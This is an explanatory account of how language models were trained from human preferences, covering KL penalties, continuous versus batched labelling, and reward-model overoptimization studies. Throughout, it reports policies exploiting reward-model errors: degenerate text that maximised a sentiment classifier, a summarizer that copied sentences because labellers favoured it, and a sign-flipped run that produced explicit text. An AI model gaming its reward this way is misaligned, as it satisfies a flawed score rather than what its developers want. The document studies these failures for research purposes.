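For summarization, the team fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, so at β = 0.03 a gain of one standard deviation in reward could offset the penalty for 33 nats of divergence. The restraint is tighter than that figure may suggest, because a summary could run to 75 tokens. Over that length, 33 nats is 0.44 per token, which means each chosen token is on average about 1.6 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy.

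### What came out without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested what happened without the penalty, using a reward that involved no human judgments. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to estimate how likely a text was to be positive, and rewarded the policy for story continuations that the classifier rated highly. The unpenalised policy reached an average score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive. It wrote the same continuation for three unrelated story openings, about love, a dress and a plane crash, and that continuation included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

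The team also tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The outputs varied slightly more and reached about the same score, but they were still gibberish that strung together words such as "instantly", "tightly" and "overwhelmingly". In the melody experiments, one version of the algorithm rewarded the network for notes that were likely under the prior but had no entropy term, and listeners liked its melodies about as much as those from the full KL penalty. The comparison is loose because the tasks and training algorithms differed, but in both cases most of the penalty's benefit came from the term that refers to the pretrained model.

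An accident at OpenAI showed that a KL penalty can keep a policy's text fluent even when the reward makes its content bad. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening.

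### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the penalty makes training a form of Bayesian inference, whereas the usual description is that it stops the policy moving too far from the reference policy. Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities and multiplies each one by how strongly the evidence supports it. The formula for π\* has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the updated, or *posterior*, distribution. As derived above, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π\*. Statisticians call this way of approximating a posterior *variational inference*.

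In the three-output example, the prior odds of the exploit against the ordinary output are 1 to 900. At β = 1, the evidence favours the exploit by e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 1.2 to 1. If the scores come straight from the Bradley-Terry model, the evidence for A over B, exp(r(A) − r(B)), is the odds that a person prefers A to B. The optimal policy's odds of writing A instead of B are then the reference policy's odds multiplied by these preference odds. An exploit is a case where the evidence is very strong but badly wrong. A larger β weakens all the evidence, right or wrong, whereas fresh labels can correct the errors.

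Korbak and colleagues argue that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this *distribution collapse*. Better exploration would not prevent it, and neither would a perfect reward model, because variety does not raise the objective. On the Bayesian view, the goal is a whole distribution over texts, so fluency and diversity carry over from the prior, which is the pretrained policy.

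This view also distinguishes two failures that the leash picture treats as one. The target distribution may be wrong, or training may fail to reach it. The exploit that takes up 48% of the outputs at β = 1 is a fault in the target, and better optimisation would only bring the policy closer to it. Ziegler and colleagues found a case where training fell short of the target. In the sentiment task, they estimated the best achievable reward at each divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training episodes, the policy's reward was still well below the estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. Developers can also use this reweighting to see what a target looks like before they train a policy to match it, as long as the target is close enough to the reference policy that the samples include the relevant texts.

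Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They point out that reward maximisation without a divergence term makes language models degenerate, while generative distributional control, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalised training. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because of the divergence term, not reward maximisation. This is good evidence that the target distribution matters, but weaker evidence about how models exploit reward-model errors, since the paper takes the reward model as given and acknowledges that such exploitation can happen. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

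One objection is that developers often don't want variety. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water needs the right answer every time, and a developer who wants ten different story ideas could reward variety directly instead of relying on pretraining text for it. Korbak and colleagues reply that even in translation or summarization, a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is frequently poor. Their argument is stronger when the reward is unreliable, because the prior then provides some of the information about which outputs are good. The quality of that information depends on the prior's training data, which is a reason to use a model fine-tuned on good answers as the reference, as in the 2020 and 2022 systems, rather than one trained only on web text.

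## What happened when a language model was trained with both?

Ziegler and colleagues trained language models with both a KL penalty and labels collected during training. They also trained matching models that had the penalty but got all their labels at the start, so comparing the two shows what continuous labelling added to the penalty.

### Four tasks

All the main models began as the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and each trained for two million episodes on one of four tasks. Two were the cheerful and descriptive story-writing tasks. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, after the abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that people write before summaries of their own posts.

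For the story tasks, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books and used the result as the reference policy. For summarization, the main runs used plain GPT-2 as the reference policy. The team added "TL;DR:" after the post or article and let the model continue. Freelancers working through the data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the comparisons.

### The label schedule

The continuous runs started with a set of labels on the reference policy's own outputs. After that, labellers judged samples from the current policy, on a schedule that the team fixed in advance. If t is the fraction of the two million episodes completed,

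labels due = initial labels + later labels × (1 − (1 − t)²)

After a tenth of training, 19% of the later labels were due, and at the halfway point 75% were. The rate at which labels came due fell linearly to zero at the end of training. The 2017 Atari schedule had a different shape but also left about a quarter of its labels for the second half. If the labellers fell behind, policy training paused until they caught up, and the program was meant to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting for them.

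The program fitted the reward model once before policy training began and 19 more times during it, at equal intervals in the number of labels. For each refit, it discarded the old reward model, put a new random output layer on the reference model, and trained it with one pass through every label collected so far. Labels arrived fastest early in training, so about half of the refits fell in the first 29% of it. By the formula, the last useful refit came a little over three-quarters of the way through, so the policy trained for roughly the last 450,000 episodes against a reward model that no longer changed.

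The reward model also stayed fixed between refits, so "continuous" labelling here meant using about 20 fixed reward models in a row. Batched labelling differs from this mostly in scale.

To track progress, the program also sent labelers questions at a steady rate, each containing two texts from the reference policy and two from the current policy. The answers showed how often labelers preferred the current policy's texts, and were also used to train the reward model.

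Ziegler and colleagues also tried sharing one network between the reward model and the policy, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. But the reward model had at most 60,000 labels to learn from, while the policy had two million episodes. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks took many passes over the labels, which made the reward model overfit, so they kept the two networks separate.

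### Continuous against one-round labelling

To compare the models trained with continuous and one-round labelling, the team generated texts from both for 1,024 passages or articles per task and had three labellers judge them. The model that at least two labellers preferred won that passage or article.

| Task | Labels in each arm | Continuous labelling won | One-round labelling won |
|---|---|---|---|
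| Cheerful stories | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive stories | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

On the story tasks, models trained with fresh labels and models trained on one round of labels were effectively tied. The 52 to 48 split does not show a real difference, because sampling error alone is about 1.6 points with 1,024 passages. Fresh labels had little to add because the one-round models already beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 labels also beat those trained on 5,000 by only 52 to 48 on one task and 53 to 47 on the other.

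Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tie may have occurred because these tasks need little data, since earlier work had shown that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The penalty probably helped too, because the controller that adjusted β kept the policy's texts fairly close to those that labellers had judged at the start.

For the story tasks, the team also trained a model using their classifier of Amazon reviews as an automatic reward. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons in 77% of cases. Some of the classifier-trained model's stories read like product reviews. One continuation of a passage about a local politician ended "I love that story. You should read it again."

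On summarization, continuous labelling won clearly on both datasets. Ziegler and colleagues give its winning share on TL;DR as 71% in their introduction but 64% in their results table, and don't explain the difference. The 64% figure is the better one to use because the table sets out how they made the comparison.

### How much weight the summarization result can bear

The team did only one training run per condition, and separate runs can differ a lot. With continuous labelling on TL;DR, a model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 by 60 to 40. On the news articles, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model but lost narrowly to one trained on 15,000. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so luck or a bad stretch of labelling can evidently produce a 60 to 40 gap. The gap between continuous and one-round labelling was only slightly larger, although the same method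 won on both datasets.

A second measure gives weaker support. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one, so it doesn't depend on the labellers. Across three versions of ROUGE, continuous labelling averaged 28.7 against 25.6 on news articles and 11.2 against 11.1 on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn in a footnote that the 3-point gap on news may be "largely noise", since they couldn't afford to repeat runs with human labellers. The continuous runs with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels scored 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7 on the same articles, a spread nearly as wide as that gap.

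Another problem is that the people who compared the finished models came from the same company, and followed the same instructions, as those who supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the model has learned to please these labellers. If the labellers had a bad habit, the model with fresher labels would have had a better chance to learn it and would have won the comparison for that reason.

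The one-round arm was also at a disadvantage. Early in the project, the team believed continuous labelling would be crucial, so they had Scale design its quality checks for very fast answers. They collected the one-round labels under the same time pressure, even though one-round labelling leaves plenty of time to check answers.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes one-round labelling as having "performed poorly" on summarization. When the researchers read samples, they noticed that the one-round model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. On balance, the evidence favours fresh labels for summarization, but one run per arm isn't enough to tell by how much.

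### The summarizer that copied

With continuous labels and a KL penalty, the summarizer learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source text. It did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

OpenAI reported how many of each model's sentences did not appear in the source text. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and counted how many made only claims the source supported.

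| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, 60,000 labels | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
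| Human-written references | 98.9% | 96.7% | not checked | not checked |

Copying had an advantage, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one. The copying was also selective. On news articles, the model began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 without this training skipped such openings too, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

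The copying model trained for two million episodes, using sixty thousand comparisons made by labellers. The labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

### Why fresh labels made it worse

The team told labellers to mark down summaries that contained information not in the text and, for news articles, quotations that did not match the article word for word. Its instructions did not mention copying.

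GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence, and those summaries were accurate, so labellers tended to choose them. The reward model learned to score copying highly, and the policy copied more. Labellers kept choosing copied summaries when they compared the new policy's outputs, so each refit again taught the reward model to score copying highly. In the Atari games, a refit lowered the score of a bad behaviour because annotators chose other clips once they saw it. Here labellers saw the behaviour and approved of it, much as the 2017 annotators had approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Fresh labels correct a reward model that has misjudged what labellers want, but when labellers' choices differ from what the designers want, more labels reinforce the unwanted behaviour.

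OpenAI attributed this to labellers wanting to work quickly. Checking for copying is fast, so they could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." This explanation is an inference from the labellers' choices, and the researchers say only that some may have worked this way.

The KL penalty did not prevent the copying either, probably because the reference policy already copied fairly often. Before RL training, GPT-2 copied about 8% of its sentences on news articles straight from the source. A policy that wrote only those sentences, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 2.5 nats per sentence. With the coefficient the team used for news, the penalty would be a quarter of a standard deviation of reward, which a strong preference among labellers would easily outweigh. On Reddit posts, GPT-2 copied less often, but the coefficient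 was smaller and the penalty came to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The supervised model copied about 16% of its news sentences, twice the rate of plain GPT-2, yet reinforcement learning raised that to only 30%. The starting point evidently mattered in some way other than its copying rate. The model that started from supervised fine-tuning had the best ROUGE scores of the team's models, but labellers preferred the copying model to it by 80 to 20 on Reddit posts and 74 to 26 on news articles.

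### Were the labellers wrong?

The researchers read the human-written references themselves and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that labellers had been judging something other than what the team meant by quality.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to the news articles with labellers they had trained and supervised closely. These labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the references, rating them 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Longer summaries tend to score higher, but the copied sentences still beat the references slightly, at 5.68, after the team corrected for length.

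They then examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which labellers had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. Stiennon and colleagues judged the labellers' ratings reasonable. So on news, part of the problem in 2019 was the references rather than the labellers.

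On Reddit, by contrast, labellers in 2019 preferred the first three sentences to the poster's own summary on 97% of posts. In 2020, with trained labellers, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying methods did poorly on Reddit posts. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the later team filtered the posts for quality and kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Some of the posters' summaries in 2019 were jokes, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic" for a long and heartfelt post about a musician, so labellers may have had good reason to prefer the copied sentences in those cases. Still, better summaries probably don't explain all of such a large change, which suggests that the labellers' habits in 2019 were a large part of the problem.

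Training on human preferences also didn't inevitably lead to copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured what share of a summary's word pairs came, in order, from the original post. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, it was 61% after pretraining, 49% after supervised fine-tuning and 46% after training on human feedback. They had changed several things at once, including the model's size, its starting point and how they worked with labellers, so it isn't possible to tell which change made the difference.

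### Three objections to continuous labelling

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their best summarization results had required continuous labelling, but they decided to stop using it and gave three reasons.

The first was the software, which gathered labels, fitted the reward model and trained the policy all at once, on many machines. This was much more complicated than running the three jobs separately, so development was slower, and a bug in any one job broke the entire run.

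The second was that the machine learning was hard to debug. Researchers like to change one component and see what happens, but here every component depended on the others. When a run went wrong, the team often had to switch briefly to one-round labelling, for instance by fitting a reward model on its own, to find the fault before switching back.

The third was quality control, which they considered the most damaging. Scale checked its freelancers by mixing in test questions whose answers a few trusted labellers had already agreed on. All the test questions used texts from the reference policy, so at the start of training a freelancer couldn't tell them from real questions. As the policy changed, the tests became easier to spot and a poorer measure of how carefully people were judging the new texts. OpenAI also reports that labels had to come back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the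 text. By the time Scale caught a careless worker, the program might already have used some of that worker's answers to train the reward model.

Drops in label quality often went unnoticed until a run had finished or well after. The researchers blame this for the copying, which they say they failed to detect and penalise because continuous labelling made quality control harder. This is plausible, but slower labelling alone would not have helped much if nobody had told the labellers that copying was a fault.

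The team was also late to notice the sign-reversal bug, which trained the policy to write the content that labellers rated worst. They were asleep during the run and found out after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues proposed a safeguard modelled on the cord in Toyota's factories, which any assembly-line worker can pull when something is wrong. It would let any labeller stop a training run that was producing bad output, but it only works if labellers see what the policy writes during training. With a frozen reward model, nobody outside the team needs to look at the output until the run is over, so someone other than the labellers has to monitor it.

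### Batches

Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and retraining the reward model from scratch after each round on all the labels so far. Labels could then take days instead of minutes to arrive, which would leave time to check them, and researchers could work on the reward model separately.

They saw another benefit in collecting a large batch of texts before requesting labels. A program could then select the texts from which the reward model would learn the most, whereas one that requests labels immediately has to use whatever the policy has just written. Existing methods for this selection, known as active learning, would apply without changes because the labels only train the reward model.

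The team recommended batched labelling without having tried it. The closest evidence they cited was from 2016, when Jiwei Li and colleagues compared batched and continuous training of a dialogue system in a restricted setting and found that they performed about equally well in simulation.

Within a single run, the later systems of Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues use a KL penalty and a frozen reward model, like the one-round arm that had lost on summarization. Unlike that arm, they also use labels for outputs from policies trained in earlier rounds. The 2019 team had recommended batched labelling for practical reasons, even though their own summarization results favored continuous labelling. Neither they nor Stiennon and colleagues compared the two on the same task.

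## Did labelling costs drive the move to batches?

The label counts don't support the idea that labelling costs drove the move to batches, even though judging two summaries takes a person roughly thirty times as long as judging two video clips. OpenAI's first batched system used about 65,000 comparisons, slightly more than the 60,000 in its largest continuous runs, and the team took more care over each one. Batching removed the deadline for returning labels and let researchers use the same labels in many experiments.

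### What a comparison costs

Christiano and colleagues gave the cost of an Atari run in a footnote. Labelling 5,000 pairs at three to five seconds each took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per pair. A day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU) cost about $25. The team saw little to gain from using fewer labels when compute already cost nearly as much.

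Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues reported that their 64,832 comparisons had taken "thousands of labeler hours". That averages 111 seconds per comparison if the total was 2,000 hours, or over four and a half minutes if it was 5,000. At the 2017 wage, a two-minute comparison would cost 24 cents and 2,000 hours would cost $14,500. The team did not publish its pay rates, so the actual cost may have been several times higher.

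Labellers probably spent most of that time reading. A Reddit post could run to 512 tokens and each summary to 48, for a total of about 450 words, which an adult reads in roughly two minutes. To find out what a summary left out or made up, a labeller has to read the whole post, whereas someone watching a clip of Pong can see at once whether the paddle missed the ball.

Ibarz and colleagues had already complained that preferences yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so text comparisons that take two minutes each yield at most 30 bits an hour.

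Compute costs also rose. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, which would cost about $7,400 at the 2017 rental price and more on newer hardware. By this rough estimate, labour and compute costs still differed by only a small factor, as they had for Atari. The team also used the labels for every policy it trained, while the 320 GPU-days produced only one.

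Buying more labels was not an especially good use of money either. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 labels would take more than 1,000 hours at two minutes each. But they measured accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same general kind, so the result doesn't show how much a label on new behaviour would improve the reward model.

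### Paying for labels and waiting for them

The total cost of labels is separate from their *latency*, the time between the policy generating a text and the label coming back. Batching allows labels to come back later, but it doesn't make labellers read faster.

Labelling delays hardly mattered in 2017, when one contractor could supply five hours of labels during a day-long run. But 65,000 two-minute comparisons would take one person about a year of full-time work. Finishing them during a week-long training run would require more than 50 full-time labellers, all trained beforehand and available that week. The 2019 system paused training when labels fell behind, so slow labelling would leave expensive hardware idle. Fast labelling left little time to catch careless workers, which Ziegler and colleagues considered the most damaging problem.

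Label counts also leave out the cost of checking labellers. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short run, test questions and discarded answers from poor workers could easily cost more than the labelling itself, though in their longer runs the extra cost was modest. A company can spread this cost by keeping good workers from one project to the next, which is easier when labelling doesn't have to start and stop with training runs.

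Batches also make labels reusable. In a continuous run, most labels describe the outputs of that run's own policy, so each new experiment needs new labels. For each summarization dataset, Ziegler and colleagues trained continuous models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, a total of up to 105,000 labels to study one question with one run per setting. Stiennon and colleagues needed no new labels to train reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on portions of a single stored dataset, or to try at least seven learning rates and three to ten random seeds for each main reward model.

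### How OpenAI collected labels in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired labellers, then wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, where they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

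For each comparison, labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took them to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would miss. The labellers then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, their confidence that one summary was better.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often people agreed and show labellers their disagreements. They also ran a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed hard cases by video call. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which weakened the incentive to use shortcuts such as choosing any summary that copied text. They dismissed the weakest performers.

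Labellers' standards can shift over many months. To check for this, the team included comparisons between its supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often labellers preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. Ziegler and colleagues had seen such a shift in early trials where people scored texts from 1 to 10, because labellers adjusted their scores as the policy changed.

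Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in irregular batches. They trained four generations of reward models, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 65,000 comparisons, each time using every label collected so far. They had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from, and wrote that a simpler procedure would probably have worked as well. Labels on summaries from policies trained with reinforcement learning first appear in the third generation. By the fourth, about 14,700 comparisons, or 23% of the total, included at least one such summary, and most of these were collected in the last round.

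### Did the labels get better?

Both teams measured how often labellers and researchers gave the same answer.

| Who gave the same answer | Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Four | Four | Two |
| Random answers | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% | 72% |
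| A labeller and a researcher | 44% | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |

The 2019 figures come from that paper's table of agreement rates. Its main text gives 38% for stories and 46% for Reddit summaries as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the table lists them as the agreement between two labellers.

Agreement rates are most safely compared within each paper, where the questions had the same format. On Reddit summaries in 2019, labellers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other (38% against 61%). In 2020, they agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% against 73%, with a margin of four points on the 73%). In 2019, labellers also agreed with each other slightly more than with researchers, which is consistent with a shared habit, such as favouring copied sentences. But the gap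 is only eight points, and the 38% has a margin of five.

Comparing the percentages across the two years is misleading. Random answers match half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, but correcting for chance doesn't make the percentages comparable. Suppose two people both rank summaries A and B far above C, and C above D, but each tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Asked for the best of the four, they agree 50% of the time. Asked about a random pair, they agree 92% of the time, because a coin toss decides only one of the six possible pairs. After a correction that sets random answers to 0% and perfect agreement to 100%, the scores are 33% and 83%, even though their opinions are the same in both tests.

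The 77% figure is also the most favourable one. It covers comparisons between summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and leaves out cases where either person was indifferent. The estimate for the reward model's whole training set is 73%.

Two researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from the human who wrote the post, but only about 65% of the time on two varied samples from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. With two options, 80% agreement means that one person's answer carries about 0.28 bits of information about the other's, and 65% means about 0.07 bits. By this measure, a label on two outputs of a trained policy provides about a quarter as much information for the same reading time. Continuous labelling mostly collects labels of this kind, but they are the only labels that show what the newest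 policy is doing wrong, so they may justify the extra reading time.

The 2019 agreement rates come only from outputs of the reference policy, so they can't show whether the labels got worse as training went on.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the labour. When they tried discarding doubtful labels, the reward model generally became less accurate.

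Better labels probably contributed to the success of the 2020 system, but batches don't explain all of it. Stiennon and colleagues also changed the labeller training, the model size and the starting policy, and gave the value function its own network. They tested the separate value network on its own, but they didn't run a continuous-labelling version of the new system, so we can't tell from their results how much the batches contributed. A well-trained team could in principle have labelled a continuous run, though detailed feedback and video calls would have been hard to fit in with answers due in half an hour.

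### InstructGPT and the three-step recipe

Ouyang and colleagues had to cover a much wider range of tasks than summarization, from brainstorming to answering questions about code. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, after a screening test on recognising sensitive content, ranking outputs as the researchers did and writing careful answers to sensitive prompts. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with people working on the task full-time.

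The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have produced unusually consistent judges. It may still have served its main purpose of finding people alert to harmful outputs.

The method has three steps:

1. Labellers write answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tune GPT-3 on them. The training set had about 12,700 prompts.
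2. Labellers rank several model outputs for each prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings. This set had about 33,200 prompts.
3. PPO trains the fine-tuned model against the reward model, with a KL penalty. This step used about 31,100 customer prompts and no human labels.

People therefore do all their work before the third step begins. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers can repeat the second and third steps with comparisons of the best current policy's outputs, but they did not specify how many times. Most of their own comparisons were of outputs from supervised policies. They also got fresh data, more slowly, from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, who wrote most of the prompts used in the second step.

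Rankings produced more comparisons per hour of labelling. Prompts in the second step averaged 199 tokens, and labellers' own answers to customer prompts averaged 88. If model outputs were about as long as those answers, a labeller would read about 375 tokens to compare two outputs. Ranking nine outputs would take about 990 tokens of reading but produce 36 pairs, or about 28 tokens per pair.

Those 36 pairs carry less information than 36 independent comparisons. If a labeller prefers A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C follows. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together prevented this and saved compute, since the model had to process each answer only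 once. With four to nine answers per prompt, the training set contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), and reinforcement learning used 60. Together that was under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that data and compute, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost to train. They still had only one labeller judge most comparisons, to save money. The price of labels therefore gave a company that had already paid for GPT-3 a reason to use them efficiently, but little reason to stop collecting new ones.

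### Does a machine labeller change the answer?

People read no faster than they did in 2020, and longer or more technical answers take longer to judge. Judging them may also require an expert, whose time costs far more than the minimum wage. Ouyang and colleagues already told labellers to skip comparisons they didn't know enough to assess.

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons, which is known as *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*. Reading every post and pair of summaries in the 2020 dataset would take at most about 39 million tokens. That would cost about $200 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, while paying people the minimum wage to do the work would cost at least $14,500. A model can also answer in seconds and handle many questions at once, so training would hardly have to wait. If developers found a fault in the instructions, such as the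 missing rule about copying in 2019, they could correct it and relabel the whole dataset within hours.

Cheap, fast labels are useful only if they match what the designers want. When Ziegler and colleagues used their sentiment classifier as an automatic labeller, 20,000 to 60,000 labels were enough to train a policy that scored nearly as well on the classifier as one trained on it directly. Yet people much preferred stories from the model trained on human comparisons. Modern language models judge text far better than that small classifier, but a policy can still exploit their mistakes, and labelling its newest outputs won't help if the labeller rates them highly. The risk is greater if the labeller and the policy come from similar pretraining and miss the same flaws.

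People therefore still have to check the machine labeller, but that takes much less time than labelling everything themselves. A person who spent two minutes on each comparison could check 1,000 in about 33 hours, while training continued. Using a machine labeller largely removes the deadline that made quality control so hard in 2019, but it doesn't make a continuous system any simpler to build or debug.

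## Can a KL penalty prevent reward model exploitation?

With batched labelling, the reward model stays fixed throughout a training run, so the KL penalty has to limit exploitation, as fresh labels did in the Atari games. Fresh labels lower an exploit's score once annotators have seen it and chosen other outputs, and the policy can keep improving in other respects. The KL term leaves that score unchanged and penalizes every departure from the reference policy, good or bad.

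The KL penalty depends on how likely a text is under the reference policy, which can be a poor guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries and checked how often labellers preferred the one to which the supervised models assigned higher probability. When both summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, labellers preferred the more probable one half the time or less, while the reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs. So the penalty can't make up for a reward model that has gone wrong.

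### Quality rises, then falls

In 2020 the same team tested how far a policy could safely move from its starting point. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different value of β, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with those Reddit posters had written. Policies trained with a smaller β moved further.

Policies that diverged slightly from the reference policy produced better summaries. As the divergence grew, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and then less than before. At the largest divergences, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences. One policy reached a divergence of 250 nats. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token, which means each chosen token was, on geometric average, about 180 times as likely under the trained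 policy as under the reference policy.

A strong enough penalty therefore prevented over-optimization, but the team couldn't tell from the reward model's scores how strong it had to be, and needed human comparisons to find out. Hand-written metrics can also be over-optimized. When the team picked summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they picked by any of their reward models.

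### A model in place of the labellers

Mapping this curve in detail takes more labels than researchers can afford, because small differences between policies show up only over many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels, then optimized against a small model while tracking the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually larger because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the size gap imitates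 this limitation.

Gao and colleagues optimized with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the starting policy, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed

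best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. More labels also helped, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

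In the second formula, the gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). It falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the distance at the peak and e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence. By this formula, a policy that reaches that divergence is no better than the one it started from.

### Does the penalty do more than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues then trained policies with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Policies at the same divergence had the same gold score with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the run settle sooner, which the team compares to early stopping, where developers end a run before the policy moves too far.

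At any given divergence, the penalty raised the score from the small reward model with no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalised policies were exploiting the reward model's errors more. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They caution that the result could be very sensitive to training settings.

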